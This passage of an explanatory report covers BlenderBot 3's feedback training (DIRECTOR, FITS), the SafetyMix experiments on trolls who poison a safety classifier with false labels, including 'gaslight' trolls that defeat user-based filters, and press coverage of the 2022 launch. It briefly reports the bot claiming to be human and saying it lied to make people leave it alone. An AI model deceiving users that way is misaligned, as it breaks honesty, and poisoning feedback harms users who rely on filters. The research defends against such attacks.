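| metric | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 17% |
| racing | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 69% |
| key | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 14% |

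Z, the sum of the products, is 0.35. The language model alone would have favoured "metric", but the classifier has learned from disliked replies that this word tends to lead to bad ones. With γ at 2, "metric" falls to 3% and "racing" rises to 86%. With γ at 0, the classifier has no effect. Developers can change γ when the model generates text, without retraining it. In a test on safe replies, the best DIRECTOR model used a γ of 0.2 in training and 5 when generating text.

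A rating of a whole reply doesn't show which word was at fault. The simplest approach labels every token in a disliked reply as bad, including harmless ones such as "is", so the classifier has to learn from many examples which words tend to make a reply bad.

Arora and colleagues tested the method by having a 400-million-parameter model reply to abusive Wikipedia comments. A separate classifier judged 60.7% of the ordinary model's replies safe, 74.6% with reranking and 90.3% with DIRECTOR, while the quality of replies in friendly conversation barely changed. People who compared replies to 150 of these comments judged 107 of DIRECTOR's safe and 54 of the ordinary model's. Both rates are lower than the classifier's, but the gap between the models is about as large. DIRECTOR took 0.32 seconds per example, against 0.23 for the ordinary model and nearly 2 for FUDGE, an earlier method that runs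 a separate classifier on candidate words. The shared layers made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text in some experiments.

### What the workers preferred

Xu and colleagues had workers hold FITS conversations with each retrained model. The table shows the share of replies in which the worker found no fault and the worker's final rating of the bot out of 5.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2: good replies | Rating | SeeKeR: good replies | Rating |
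|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Thumbs, reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 | – | – |
| Thumbs, reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Thumbs, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Free text | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Corrections to the failing step | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Corrections to the failing step and thumbs, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

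Every kind of feedback raised the share of good replies. Corrections to the failing step raised it more than any other single kind, and the best models combined them with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These models used the corrections to train DIRECTOR's language-modelling head and the ratings to train its classifier head.

How much thumbs alone helped depended on the model. For BlenderBot 2, they helped less than corrected replies, and all three models trained on them received slightly lower final ratings than the original. For SeeKeR, thumbs with DIRECTOR beat corrected replies and came within 1.2 percentage points of step-level corrections. This may be because SeeKeR already produced a good reply about half the time, so steering it away from its worse options was often enough, whereas a weaker model may need to be shown a good reply.

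These percentages probably overstate how well all the bots performed, because workers corrected them during the conversations. A bot that had just been given the right search query was more likely to write a good next reply than one whose mistake went uncorrected.

An automatic test found almost no improvement on new tasks. Xu and colleagues set aside 114 tasks that were absent from training and measured how many words each model's replies shared with replies that workers had approved or written. On familiar tasks, the best training raised SeeKeR's score from 18.2 to 19.0. On the new ones, the score went from 20.8 to 20.9, and step-level corrections without DIRECTOR lowered it to 19.9. Word overlap is a crude measure, since two good replies can share few words, but these results suggest that SeeKeR had mostly improved at the tasks it was trained on.

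Training SeeKeR on the second round of feedback raised its score to 19.5 on familiar tasks and 21.5 on new ones. The researchers took this as evidence that repeated deployment and retraining help. But the second round had nearly twice as many bot messages as the first, so the gain may have come as much from more data as from talking to an improved bot.

### BlenderBot 3's score of 64.8%

Meta trained the released BlenderBot 3 on the step-level corrections from FITS, "but not yet DIRECTOR", as Shuster and colleagues put it. They expected to use the findings more fully in the next release, once they had enough conversations from the public. (For the 2023 retraining, Xu and colleagues chose a different method, CRINGE loss, which had scored slightly higher than DIRECTOR on FITS in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022).)

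On the FITS tasks, workers judged 64.8% of the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3's replies good and gave the model an average rating of 4.08. OPT-175B, the model Meta had built it from, reached 31.0% when given only instructions and 43.0% when also given examples. Xu and colleagues concluded that feedback on small models greatly improves much larger ones, which would be very useful to a project that planned to keep replacing its model.

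The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from that feedback, because BlenderBot 3 differed from OPT-175B in all its fine-tuning, not only in the FITS data. SeeKeR, with 2.7 billion parameters, had reached 49.3% before any training on FITS data, so other training on search and conversation clearly helps a lot. BlenderBot 3 scored 5.7 points above the best version of SeeKeR, but it was far larger, had different training data and used feedback from the second round. Measuring the contribution of FITS would have required a second 175-billion-parameter model with the same training except for the FITS data. The researchers could have measured the effect of size by testing the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, which their comparison on these tasks left out.

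### What the public was likely to give

Meta paid FITS workers to rate every reply. In Shuster and colleagues' early figures for the largest model, visitors to the public website clicked thumbs-up on 4.0% of its messages and thumbs-down on about 3%. The website did not collect the kind of feedback that had worked best in the tests, because the menu that followed a thumbs-down had no option for a bad search query and visitors had no way to correct one.

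A large number of visitors could partly make up for the low rate of feedback. If visitors rated 7% of the bot's messages, the site would need about 550,000 messages to gather as many ratings as the first round of FITS training data held, which is realistic for a free public chatbot. But most bad replies probably go unmarked, so developers can't treat a missing thumbs-down as approval. Although visitors wanted different things from BlenderBot 3 than workers did, the workers found fault with 35% of its replies, far more than the 3% that visitors gave a thumbs-down.

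Two months after the launch, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, tried to make better use of sparse feedback. They kept the ratings and corrections for only 20% of the bot messages in the FITS training data, but kept all of the free-text complaints. One model learned to predict the missing ratings. Another learned to rewrite a bad reply using the complaint about it, and the first model picked the best of 60 rewrites. Adding the chosen rewrites to the training data improved the final chatbot.

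The rating model was about 95% accurate on FITS when it could read the person's next message, and about 75% without it. But FITS workers had to explain every bad reply, so the next message often showed whether the reply was bad. On 923 replies from the BlenderBot 3 website, where visitors could carry on talking without explaining, its F1 score was 71 out of 100 with the next message and 65 without. The method also needed human corrections for a fifth of the replies, and in practice paid workers would still have to provide them.

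Hostile users could also use corrections to add harmful text to the training data, as they could with the self-feeding chatbot, whereas a false thumbs-down can only mislabel something the bot wrote. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this risk, but their experiment with paid workers did not test for it.

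## Separating trolls from helpful users: the SafetyMix experiments

Ju and colleagues tested what hostile users can do to a model that learns from them. They trained a safety classifier rather than a chatbot, using messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe, many of them deliberately wrongly. A classifier suits this test because each label is either right or wrong, so researchers can measure the damage. The situation is also realistic, because if developers retrain a filter on visitors' reports, trolls can teach it that slurs are harmless or that small talk is dangerous.

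### Real messages, simulated users

The resulting benchmark, SafetyMix, assigns real messages to invented users. The messages come from Build-It Break-It Fix-It, one of the collections used to build BlenderBot 3's own safety classifier, and the researchers already knew the correct label for each. They gave each user about ten messages, with a standard deviation of two, and a way of labelling them. One experiment had roughly twenty users, half of them trolls, with 200 messages for training and 24 for validation, the stage at which developers choose settings and decide when to stop training. The classifier had 128 million parameters and had already been trained on Reddit discussions.

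Some of the messages are much harder to judge than others. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, collected offensive messages in two ways. For the "standard" set, crowdworkers wrote something unacceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". For the "adversarial" set, the message also had to fool a classifier. In a blind check of 100 messages of each kind, 13% of the standard ones contained profanity and none of the adversarial ones did. The adversarial ones relied more on negation (23%, compared with 12% of the standard ones), figurative language (19% compared with 11%) and knowledge of the world (14% compared with 8%). One adversarial message mentioned "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. Others were offensive only to a reader who knew that many cultures object to eating cats. Safe messages,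 which make up nine tenths of the pool, came from conversations between crowdworkers who were getting to know each other.

Ju and colleagues defined one kind of helper and six kinds of troll:

| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard | Correct |
| Standard troll | Standard | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Adversarial | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Standard | Random 80% of the time |
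| Safe troll | Standard and adversarial | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Standard and adversarial | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, and all of them unsafe | Always "safe" |

These habits do different amounts of damage. When standard trolls supply half the data, about 80 of the 200 labels are wrong. Lazy trolls would do less harm, with only about 40 wrong labels, because a random label is right half the time. A safe troll whose messages follow the mix of the pool is right nine times out of ten, so it looks like a rather careless helper. But all its mistakes are on unsafe messages, which are scarce and which the classifier most needs to learn from.

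### Checking each message on its own

Most of the defences begin with cross-validation. Ju and colleagues split the 200 messages into three parts, or folds, and classified each fold with a model trained on the other two. No message was therefore classified by a model that had been trained on it. This matters because a network with 128 million parameters can memorise 200 labels, including the wrong ones, and its predictions would then match all of them.

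Each user's label gets a trust score equal to the probability the classifier assigns to that label. If the classifier gives a message a 40% chance of being safe, a "safe" label gets a trust score of 0.4 and an "unsafe" label gets 0.6.

Per-example removal discards every example whose label has a trust score below a threshold. Per-example flipping keeps the message and reverses the label, which preserves a usable example when the user lied. But if the classifier is wrong, flipping turns a correct label into an incorrect one, whereas removal only loses an example.

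The checking classifiers are also trained on labels from trolls. With standard trolls, about two in five of these labels are wrong, and the method works only because the majority are correct. The model also benefits from having already learned a good deal of English from Reddit.

Soft bootstrapping, a technique from 2014, skips the cross-validation and changes the training target. The classifier normally learns to match the user's label exactly. Here it learns to match a blend:

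target = β × user's label + (1 − β) × classifier's current estimate

Suppose β is 0.9, a user labels a message safe (which counts as 1), and the classifier currently gives it only a 20% probability of being safe. The target becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The classifier's estimate lowers the target only slightly, so a large number of false labels can still train the classifier to make wrong predictions.

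Trolls contribute both training and validation messages, so Ju and colleagues cleaned both sets. They trained a new classifier on the filtered training set, used it to clean the 24 validation messages, and then trained the final classifier on the remaining messages. Each filtered classifier therefore requires five training runs, which take little compute at this size but would take a lot for a large model.

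### Adding the user's record

Someone who gives one bad label on purpose will probably give more. Per-user removal therefore averages the trust scores of everything a user contributed and deletes all of it if the average is too low, even if a few of the messages were truthful. But this also throws out a troll's correct labels, and it accepts every label from a troll whose average just clears the threshold. Per-user plus per-example removal considers both the user's average and the score of the individual message.

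Soft PURR, short for per-user robust removal, merges the two into one number:

combined trust = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the same user's other labels

Suppose two users label the same doubtful message safe, and the classifier gives this label a trust of 0.4. User A's other labels average 0.9 and user B's average 0.3. With equal weights (α = 0.5), A's label scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and B's scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5, the researchers keep A's label and drop B's. Per-example removal would have dropped both, because it uses only the 0.4. But if A labelled another message safe and the classifier gave that label a trust of only 0.05, the combined score would be 0.475 and the researchers would drop even A's label.

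Ju and colleagues mistakenly say that setting α to 0 turns soft PURR into per-example removal. In their formula, an α of 0 ignores the message's own score and leaves only the user's other scores, so per-example removal corresponds to an α of 1. Shuster and colleagues instead describe the method as the message's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores. In that version, an α of 0 does give per-example removal, but the sum grows with the number of messages. A troll with twenty other labels at 0.3 would total 6, while a helper with five at 0.9 would total only 4.5. Anyone who reimplements the method from Shuster and colleagues' description would have to correct for this, for example by averaging.

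### Error rates

The error rate is the share of test messages that the finished classifier labels wrongly. For the oracle row of the table, the researchers, who knew which users were trolls, deleted everything those users had contributed.

| Method | Helpers only | Half standard trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Per-example flipping | 6% | 23% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% |
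| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% |
| Per-user plus per-example removal | 5% | 12% |
| Oracle removal of all troll data | 4% | 8% |

Even perfect detection of trolls leaves the error at 8%, twice the rate with only helpers, because removing the trolls' data halves the training set. Perfect detection would have reduced the error by 23 points, and the best method reduced it by 19. When there were no trolls, the defences raised the error by at most two points.

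Shuster and colleagues concluded that user-based methods outperform those that look at single messages. The table supports this for the two methods that combine both kinds of evidence, but per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal (23% against 19%). With about ten labels per user and an unreliable classifier to score them, removing users based on their average score alone seems to discard too much good data or keep too much bad data.

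Whether 12% is a good error rate depends on how the researchers weighted safe and unsafe messages. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, reused the test set and reports that it contains 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages. If every message counts equally, a classifier that labelled everything safe would be wrong only 10% of the time and would beat the best defence. But the training commands that Ju and colleagues released treat safe and unsafe messages as two separate tasks, so the error rate may give the two classes equal weight. Labelling everything safe would then produce a 50% error rate, and 12% would be good. The results for gaslight trolls fit this second reading better.

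### Why gaslight trolls won

Gaslight trolls write subtle unsafe messages and mark all of them safe. With no defence in place, they brought the classifier's error to 21%, a lower error than standard trolls caused. The defences increased the error, which rose to between 28% and 38% with user-based methods.

Cross-validation can detect trolls only if the classifier learns something about the correct labels, and for the gaslight trolls' messages it did not. The helpers in SafetyMix contribute standard messages, whose offensive examples are comparatively plain. The figurative insults without swearing come only from trolls, who label them safe. A classifier trained on this mixture learns that such messages are safe, so its predictions on the held-out fold match the gaslight trolls' false labels.

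More honest data of the standard kind would not have solved this. Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and all their standard messages, thousands of them, correctly labelled. It reached an F1 score of 88.0 out of 100 on new standard messages but only 41.8 on adversarial ones. A similar classifier trained on correctly labelled adversarial messages reached 67.6 on the adversarial ones. So recognising subtle insults takes correctly labelled examples of them, which SafetyMix's helpers never provide.

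User-based methods probably did worse than no defence because they favour users whose labels consistently agree with the classifier. A gaslight troll's labels never contradict it, so the troll looks trustworthy. Some of a helper's labels do contradict it, especially the correct "unsafe" ones, because they are outnumbered. If helpers' messages follow the mix of the pool, the 200 training messages include only about ten marked unsafe, against a hundred insults marked safe, so each of those ten that the filter deletes is a large loss.

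This kind of attack takes more effort than swearing at a bot, because the troll has to write insults that a classifier would miss and then vouch for them. On the BlenderBot 3 website, visitors rated the bot's messages rather than their own, so a gaslight troll would have had to coax the bot into a subtle insult and then click thumbs-up. Crowdworkers had regularly done this kind of coaxing in Meta's earlier safety research.

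### 527 utterances from the website

Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on early data from the BlenderBot 3 website, 527 utterances from 81 conversations. They judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of all human messages) were rude. The rest were poor for other reasons, so a filter built to catch abuse would have missed most of the messages that a chatbot should not learn from.

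As on the benchmark, user-based methods detected the poor messages better than methods that looked at each message alone. On this evidence, Shuster and colleagues announced that Meta would filter its future training data by user, which it did for BlenderBot 3x in 2023. The evidence was weak for such a decision, because a conversation supplied six or seven utterances on average, fewer than the ten messages per user in SafetyMix, and 81 conversations can include only a few determined trolls.

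In SafetyMix, trolls give false labels to messages that may themselves be harmless, whereas the website test measured whether messages were fit to learn from. False labels and unfit messages often go together, but a visitor who swears at the bot for misreading a web page may be giving accurate feedback, and a polite visitor may click thumbs-down at random. User-based filtering would work best if bad messages and bad ratings came from the same people, which neither test established.

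### Too few labels from each person

Most visitors to a public chatbot would not leave even ten labels. At the 7% rate seen on the BlenderBot 3 website, a visitor would have to read about 140 replies to leave that many. Developers could average over typed messages instead, which are far more plentiful, but then they would be using how politely a person chats to infer whether that person rates replies honestly.

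*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much data a reliability score needs, using paid annotators. The study used 10,461 comparisons in which 227 people had chosen the better of two replies or called a tie. The method first guesses the right answer to each comparison from the votes. It then estimates how often each annotator answers "the first reply", "the second" or "a tie" when each of these is the guessed answer. Next, it recomputes the answers, giving more weight to annotators with better records, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. An annotator who answered at random would score about 0.33 on the resulting scale, and the average was 0.646.

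Huang and colleagues found that most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled too few comparisons for the method to reach a stable estimate. A developer who dropped everyone with a low score would therefore have dropped newcomers along with bad annotators, and nearly all users of a public website are newcomers.

The scores were still useful. Huang and colleagues discarded tied comparisons and gave less weight to comparisons where reliable annotators disagreed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 46.6% of comparisons in a test on difficult requests, against 43.7% with ordinary training. The same change slightly lowered the result for a second model, with 7 billion parameters, from 78.2% to 77.1%, although it helped with some other training methods. As far as anyone knows, nobody in this dataset was trying to do harm, so the experiment is more relevant to carelessness and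 honest disagreement than to trolls.

### Knowing who is who

SafetyMix gives every user-based method an exact record of which messages belong to which person. But trolls on a public chatbot can clear their cookies or open a new account to start again without a record. If they do so after every few messages, user-based filtering has too few messages from each apparent user to combine.

Huang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with a second dataset, whose publishers had not released the annotators' identities. They grouped the labels by their position in each list of annotations, as if the first label always came from the same person. This still improved most of their results. The method works if the positions differ systematically, for example if annotators in one position tend to give higher scores. It would not detect a troll who uses a different name each day.

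### When trolls outnumber helpers

Cross-validation relies on most labels being right. In SafetyMix with standard trolls, 60% of them are, because half the users are honest and the trolls label correctly a fifth of the time. A coordinated group could push that share below half, and such groups form quickly, as happened with Tay. The classifier would then learn the trolls' labels, and the filter would start to remove helpful users.

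Ilagan addressed this with a method from automated essay scoring. Essay graders differ in strictness, so testing organisations have several people mark each essay and estimate each grader's habits by comparing their marks. Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages from the collection that SafetyMix uses, with each message going to five randomly chosen users. Latent class analysis, the statistical technique behind the method, sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user calls a message in either group safe. A user who is consistently wrong is as informative as one who is consistently right, since the developer can reverse the labels.

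The method detects two groups but can't determine which one is safe. Ilagan assumed the larger group is safe, reasoning that any decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half the time. The analysis uses only the pattern of labels, not the text, so it needs no graphics processor.

In the simulations, 50% or 90% of the users were trolls. When 90% were trolls who gave the wrong label 95% of the time, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When 90% were trolls who labelled at random, it did badly, and sometimes worse than the vote. Random labels contain no pattern to reverse, so bored visitors who label at random are a harder problem for this method than an organised campaign. Ilagan lacked the computing resources to compare the method directly with cross-validation, and only argued that cross-validation would have done worse.

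The design may have an advantage against gaslight trolls, though Ilagan did not test this. These trolls succeed in SafetyMix because nobody else labels their messages. If four other people also label a subtle insult, and some of them are honest, their labels could contradict the troll's.

This method places a heavier burden on users. Each of Ilagan's users labelled twenty messages on average, about five times as many as cross-validation would have required for the same number of users and messages. Users would also be reading other people's conversations, which raises a privacy problem. And the method has to drop any user who gives every message the same label, because it can't estimate that person's habits. This removes safe trolls and unsafe trolls, but it would also remove some helpers. If a tenth of messages are unsafe on average, a helper who labels ten has a 35% chance of seeing only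 safe ones. At twenty messages, the chance is still 12%.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoided the need for several people to label the same item. They trained simulated robots on the preferences of simulated annotators, who saw pairs of recorded movements and chose the better one. The system learns a score R for each movement and a trust value α for each annotator at the same time. It models the probability that annotator k prefers movement i to movement j as

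P = σ(αₖ × (Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An annotator with a positive α tends to prefer the movement with the higher score. If α is near zero, the choices carry no information and the system largely ignores them. If α is negative, the annotator tends to prefer the worse movement, and the system reads each choice in reverse.

This has the same ambiguity as Ilagan's two groups. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data are equally consistent with honest annotators and lying ones. Hosseini and colleagues resolved this by starting all scores at zero and giving every annotator equal trust, so that the first step of training follows the majority. They tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and hostile annotators. When reliable annotators outnumbered hostile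 ones, the system found the right direction about 99% of the time. At a tie, it did no better than chance, and with a hostile majority it learned the opposite of what people wanted. Ilagan's method works with a hostile majority only because it assumes that most messages are safe, and there is no obvious equivalent assumption when people compare two replies.

Each annotator in these simulations judged 256 pairs, about 25 times as many labels as a SafetyMix user gives.

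### People who are hostile only some of the time

Every SafetyMix user has one fixed habit, but a real person may report the bot's mistakes carefully for a week and then join a prank. Hosseini and colleagues simulated annotators who reversed their answers in a quarter or half of cases. With three reliable annotators alongside the inconsistent one, the system still learned the right direction every time. It gave the inconsistent annotator a trust value near zero or slightly above, which limits the damage but also discards that annotator's honest answers.

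A single trust value also has to cover every subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that models of this kind usually give each annotator one reliability number for all contexts. A visitor might rate recipes honestly and sabotage every conversation about politics, and an average would then be too low for recipes and too high for politics.

The same review raises the question of whose preferences a system should learn when annotators have different values, which matters even without trolls. A filter based on agreement with the crowd can't distinguish a liar from someone who notices something the crowd misses. If most users see nothing wrong with a remark and the few people it targets mark it as unsafe, those few will have low trust scores, and user-based filtering would lower their scores on everything else they contribute. SafetyMix could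 not reveal this problem, because each message has one correct label and every helper knows it.

### Only one round of training

A chatbot project that keeps retraining would face trolls who respond to each new version, but Ju and colleagues trained and tested only once. Dinan and colleagues had earlier run three rounds with crowdworkers, who adapted quickly. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of offensive messages when there was no classifier to fool, but in only 2.6% in the first adversarial round, 1.5% in the second and 1.2% in the third. The share containing "not" rose from 5.8% in the first round to 9.8% in the third. The classifier improved on each kind of attack after training on examples of it. After training on the first two rounds, it scored 64.4 on new messages from the second but zero on the third, because the third contained only messages it had missed.

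Those workers labelled their own attacks truthfully, so each round gave the researchers correct examples of what had gone wrong, whereas trolls would label theirs falsely. With batch retraining, any false labels that pass the filter help to train the next safety classifier. If developers then use that classifier to judge the next batch of users, it will be more likely to rate people who repeat the same false labels as trustworthy.

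## The public launch in August 2022 and what the press reported

Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial on the BlenderBot 3 website with visitors recruited through advertisements. Visitors received 15,088 messages from the 3-billion-parameter version of the bot and 9,197 from the 175-billion-parameter version. They flagged 0.16% of the large model's messages as rude or inappropriate, about 15 in all, and 0.04% of the small model's, about six. Shuster and colleagues warned that they had collected the two sets of messages at different times, so the rates might not be comparable.

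The researchers also checked whether visitors rated the small model fairly. They showed a sample of rated messages to three crowdworkers, who agreed with 70% of the visitors' likes and 79% of their dislikes. A message counted as disliked if any of the three disliked it, which made agreement more likely for dislikes and less likely for likes. Even so, all three approved of about a fifth of the messages that visitors had disliked. Shuster and colleagues did not yet know whether trolls had caused the disagreements. They did find signs of trolls in the visitors' own messages, since people who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write more.

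In the launch announcement, Shuster and colleagues called the live website the bot's "most stringent safety test" and cited the 0.16% figure. They also wrote that 1.1% of users had flagged replies as incorrect or nonsensical, although the trial's 1.1% was a share of messages. The difficulty of such a test depends on who takes part, and people who arrive through an advertisement have little reason to attack a chatbot.

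### The first week

Meta opened the site to adults in the United States on Friday 5 August. The same day Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, posted the bot's opinions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. TheGamer quoted one answer, in which the bot called Zuckerberg a good businessman whose practices were not always ethical and said it was funny that he had so much money and still wore the same clothes. Other people asked about him too, and HotHardware's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg Creepy, Manipulative And Unethical* observed that the answers seemed to change very quickly.

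On Sunday 7 August, Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, posted screenshots on Twitter. In one, the bot said Donald Trump was still president. According to Futurism's *Say It Ain't So*, it also said he would begin a third term in 2024. In another, it repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish people's wealth and political influence. The Jerusalem Post reproduced these posts, including Horwitz's remark that he had used a fresh browser and a new conversation. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) described further screenshots in which the bot gave conflicting views of Trump and called Indian prime minister Narendra Modi the world's greatest president.

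The story reached the business press on Monday 8 August, when Fortune published Hearing's article. Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) covered Horwitz's exchanges and the bot's answer to a reporter at the news site Insider, in which it called Zuckerberg creepy and manipulative. In Bloomberg's own conversations, the bot was politically inconsistent. It approved of President Joe Biden in one and supported Senator Bernie Sanders in another, and it said that Beto O'Rourke, a Texas Democrat, was running for president. Some replies were merely odd, such as one that named "Cats" as the bot's favourite musical.

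CNN Business held its own conversations with the bot that week. In *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, Thorbecke (2022) reported that the bot said it was alive and human, had an Asian wife, and liked anime. It repeated that Trump was president and added that there was a lot of evidence of a stolen election. When the reporter pointed out that the bot had contradicted itself, it replied that it had lied to make people leave it alone.

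The bot often criticized Facebook. It told a reporter at the technology site CNET that it was thinking of deleting its Facebook account because of the trolls there. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* noted that the bot had told the BBC Meta exploited people for money. When the BBC's reporter, James Clayton, asked what the bot thought of him, it said it had never heard of him and that he must not be very popular. On 11 August, JNS, a Jewish news agency, also got controversial answers from the bot.

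### Where such replies could come from

Bloomberg, Hearing and Thorbecke quoted the bot's replies without the search queries and web pages behind them, which visitors could look up on the site. Readers can therefore only infer the cause of any particular reply, although the general causes of such replies are well documented.

The best-documented cause is the text Meta trained the model on. Thorbecke quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at New York University, who guessed that the company was "probably borrowing stuff from Reddit and Wikipedia". The technical report confirms that Meta used Reddit for pre-training and Wikipedia for several of the fine-tuning sets. People on Reddit argue about politics and joke about billionaires' clothes, and a model trained to predict what they write can produce similar remarks.

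Marcus also speculated that the bot called Trump president because he had been in office when people wrote most of its older training text. The O'Rourke reply fits this explanation, since O'Rourke had run for president in 2019 and was running for governor of Texas in August 2022. Older text explains the stolen-election claim less well, because most claims about evidence of fraud came after the 2020 vote. The model could have taken that idea from newer training text, a search result or the question itself.

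Search probably played a part in many of these replies, because naming a person such as Zuckerberg or Trump was likely to trigger a query. Shuster and colleagues had found that BlenderBot 3 was more likely than InstructGPT to copy information directly from search results, which could be out of date or wrong. It could therefore repeat an opinion from a page that attacked Zuckerberg without indicating that the view was someone else's.

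The chatbot's replies about being human came partly from its design. The fine-tuning data included conversations in which crowdworkers played invented characters with hobbies and families, so a claim to have a wife was a foreseeable side effect. Xu and colleagues later wrote that they had meant the model to play a human character.

The wording of the question also mattered. An article on TechYes noted that people could easily turn the bot against its creator if they asked the right questions at the right time. In safety tests before launch, the unfiltered model had also often gone along with hateful statements. Horwitz started a new conversation in a fresh browser, so earlier goading or stored notes probably didn't shape the antisemitic replies. A leading question may still have prompted them, but an ordinary visitor can also ask one without meaning any harm.

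Finally, the system chose the words of each reply partly at random, so the same question could produce different answers. If, for example, a question about the election produces an outrageous reply 1% of the time, a person who asks it once will probably see nothing strange. If 100 people ask it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets the outrageous reply, and that person is the most likely to post a screenshot. Random choice may also account for much of the change that HotHardware saw in the answers about Zuckerberg. It explains why bad replies appeared irregularly but not why the model could produce them, because it cannot add an idea to which the model assigns a very low probability.

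### Why the filters passed them

All these replies had passed the safety classifier and the keyword list, because otherwise the bot would have changed the subject. Without the classifier's scores, the reasons they passed can again only be inferred. The false statements about the election contained no abuse for the classifier to detect, and Shuster and colleagues mention no separate check for politics.

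The antisemitic replies are a harder case, because the classifier was meant to catch offensive content. In the exchanges Bloomberg quoted, the bot used no slurs and phrased its claims like social statistics, with words such as "overrepresented". Readers recognise the offence because they know the old conspiracy theory behind it. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, classes claims of Jewish control over the financial system as part of that theory. Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers had used similar background knowledge to fool a classifier.

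The insults to Zuckerberg are more surprising, because the classifier's training data included many Wikipedia comments with personal attacks. But most of those comments probably attacked the person they were addressed to, whereas the bot was answering a question about someone outside the conversation.

The classifier later had an F1 score of 51 on conversations from the website, which confirms that training on crowdworkers' conversations had left large gaps. As Xu and colleagues pointed out, the score somewhat understates the classifier's performance, because every unsafe bot message in the data was by definition one that it had missed.

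### Why a weekend could not have taught it racism

Many reports treated the bot's replies as learned from its users. Verdict (2022) wrote that the bot seemed to have "already picked up" a tendency to criticise Facebook, spread fake news and make racist remarks. The answer in Government Technology's *How long did it take for Meta’s new chatbot to start spewing* was "One weekend". Hearing wrote that the technology learns from its conversations, and both Bloomberg and Clayton compared it with Tay.

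This explanation was wrong because Meta did not update the model as people used it, so the version Horwitz used on Sunday had not been trained on Friday's and Saturday's conversations. In a note dated 8 August, Joelle Pineau, the laboratory's head, wrote that the company "will use" the conversations to improve the bot, which meant that this training was still to come. The timing does not fit either, because Woolf was already posting the bot's remarks about Zuckerberg on launch day. Silicon UK was one of the few outlets to explain that the model was static and that the researchers would use the conversations only later. JNS came closer than most by blaming the hatred in the online text that chatbots learn from.

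The bot's replies could change without any training, because the text given to the model could change. The bot kept notes on what a visitor told it, and these could affect its later replies in that conversation. Its search results also changed as people published new pages, so articles about its insults to Zuckerberg could in principle have become sources for more insults, though there is no evidence that this happened.

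Meta's own publicity encouraged the misunderstanding, and a journalist who read only the launch announcement could reasonably conclude that the bot was learning as it went. The announcement stated that as more people interact with the model, "the more it learns from its experiences". On Meta's news site, Shuster and colleagues described the bot as one that "improves through conversation". The technical report explained the batch retraining only in a footnote. The announcement also presented DIRECTOR as part of the approach, although the released model did not yet use it.

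Friday's version of the bot could already produce these replies, so Meta would have had to change the filters, the search step or the training to prevent them. Restoring that version would have fixed the problem only if visitors had corrupted the bot.

### Meta's defence and its critics

Meta (2022) had warned on its news site at launch that the bot could "still make rude or offensive comments" and gave this as its reason for collecting feedback. The website's terms also made visitors promise to report such statements. Bloomberg quoted the pledge and reported Meta's claim that it had cut offensive responses by 90%, partly by flagging "difficult prompts", but did not say how Meta measured the reduction. The best filter in the 2020 tests had achieved a similar reduction on a much smaller model. Even a 90% reduction leaves many offensive replies when many people keep trying to provoke them.

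Pineau's note gave the company's fullest answer. She called some of the offensive responses "painful" to see, and argued that researchers need public demonstrations to build robust systems and close the gap between research and products. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. She also gave the rates at which visitors had flagged the bot's messages, which the table sets beside those from the trial:

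| | Trial, 3 billion | Trial, 175 billion | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot messages | 15,088 | 9,197 | 260,000 |
| Rude or inappropriate | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| Nonsensical or incorrect | 1.25% | 1.10% | 1.36% |
| Off topic | 1.49% | 1.15% | 1% |

The 0.11% comes to about 286 messages. It is lower than the large model's rate in the trial, but the trial's figure is based on only about 15 messages and could by chance have fallen anywhere between roughly 0.09% and 0.27%, so the difference is not evidence that the bot had become politer.

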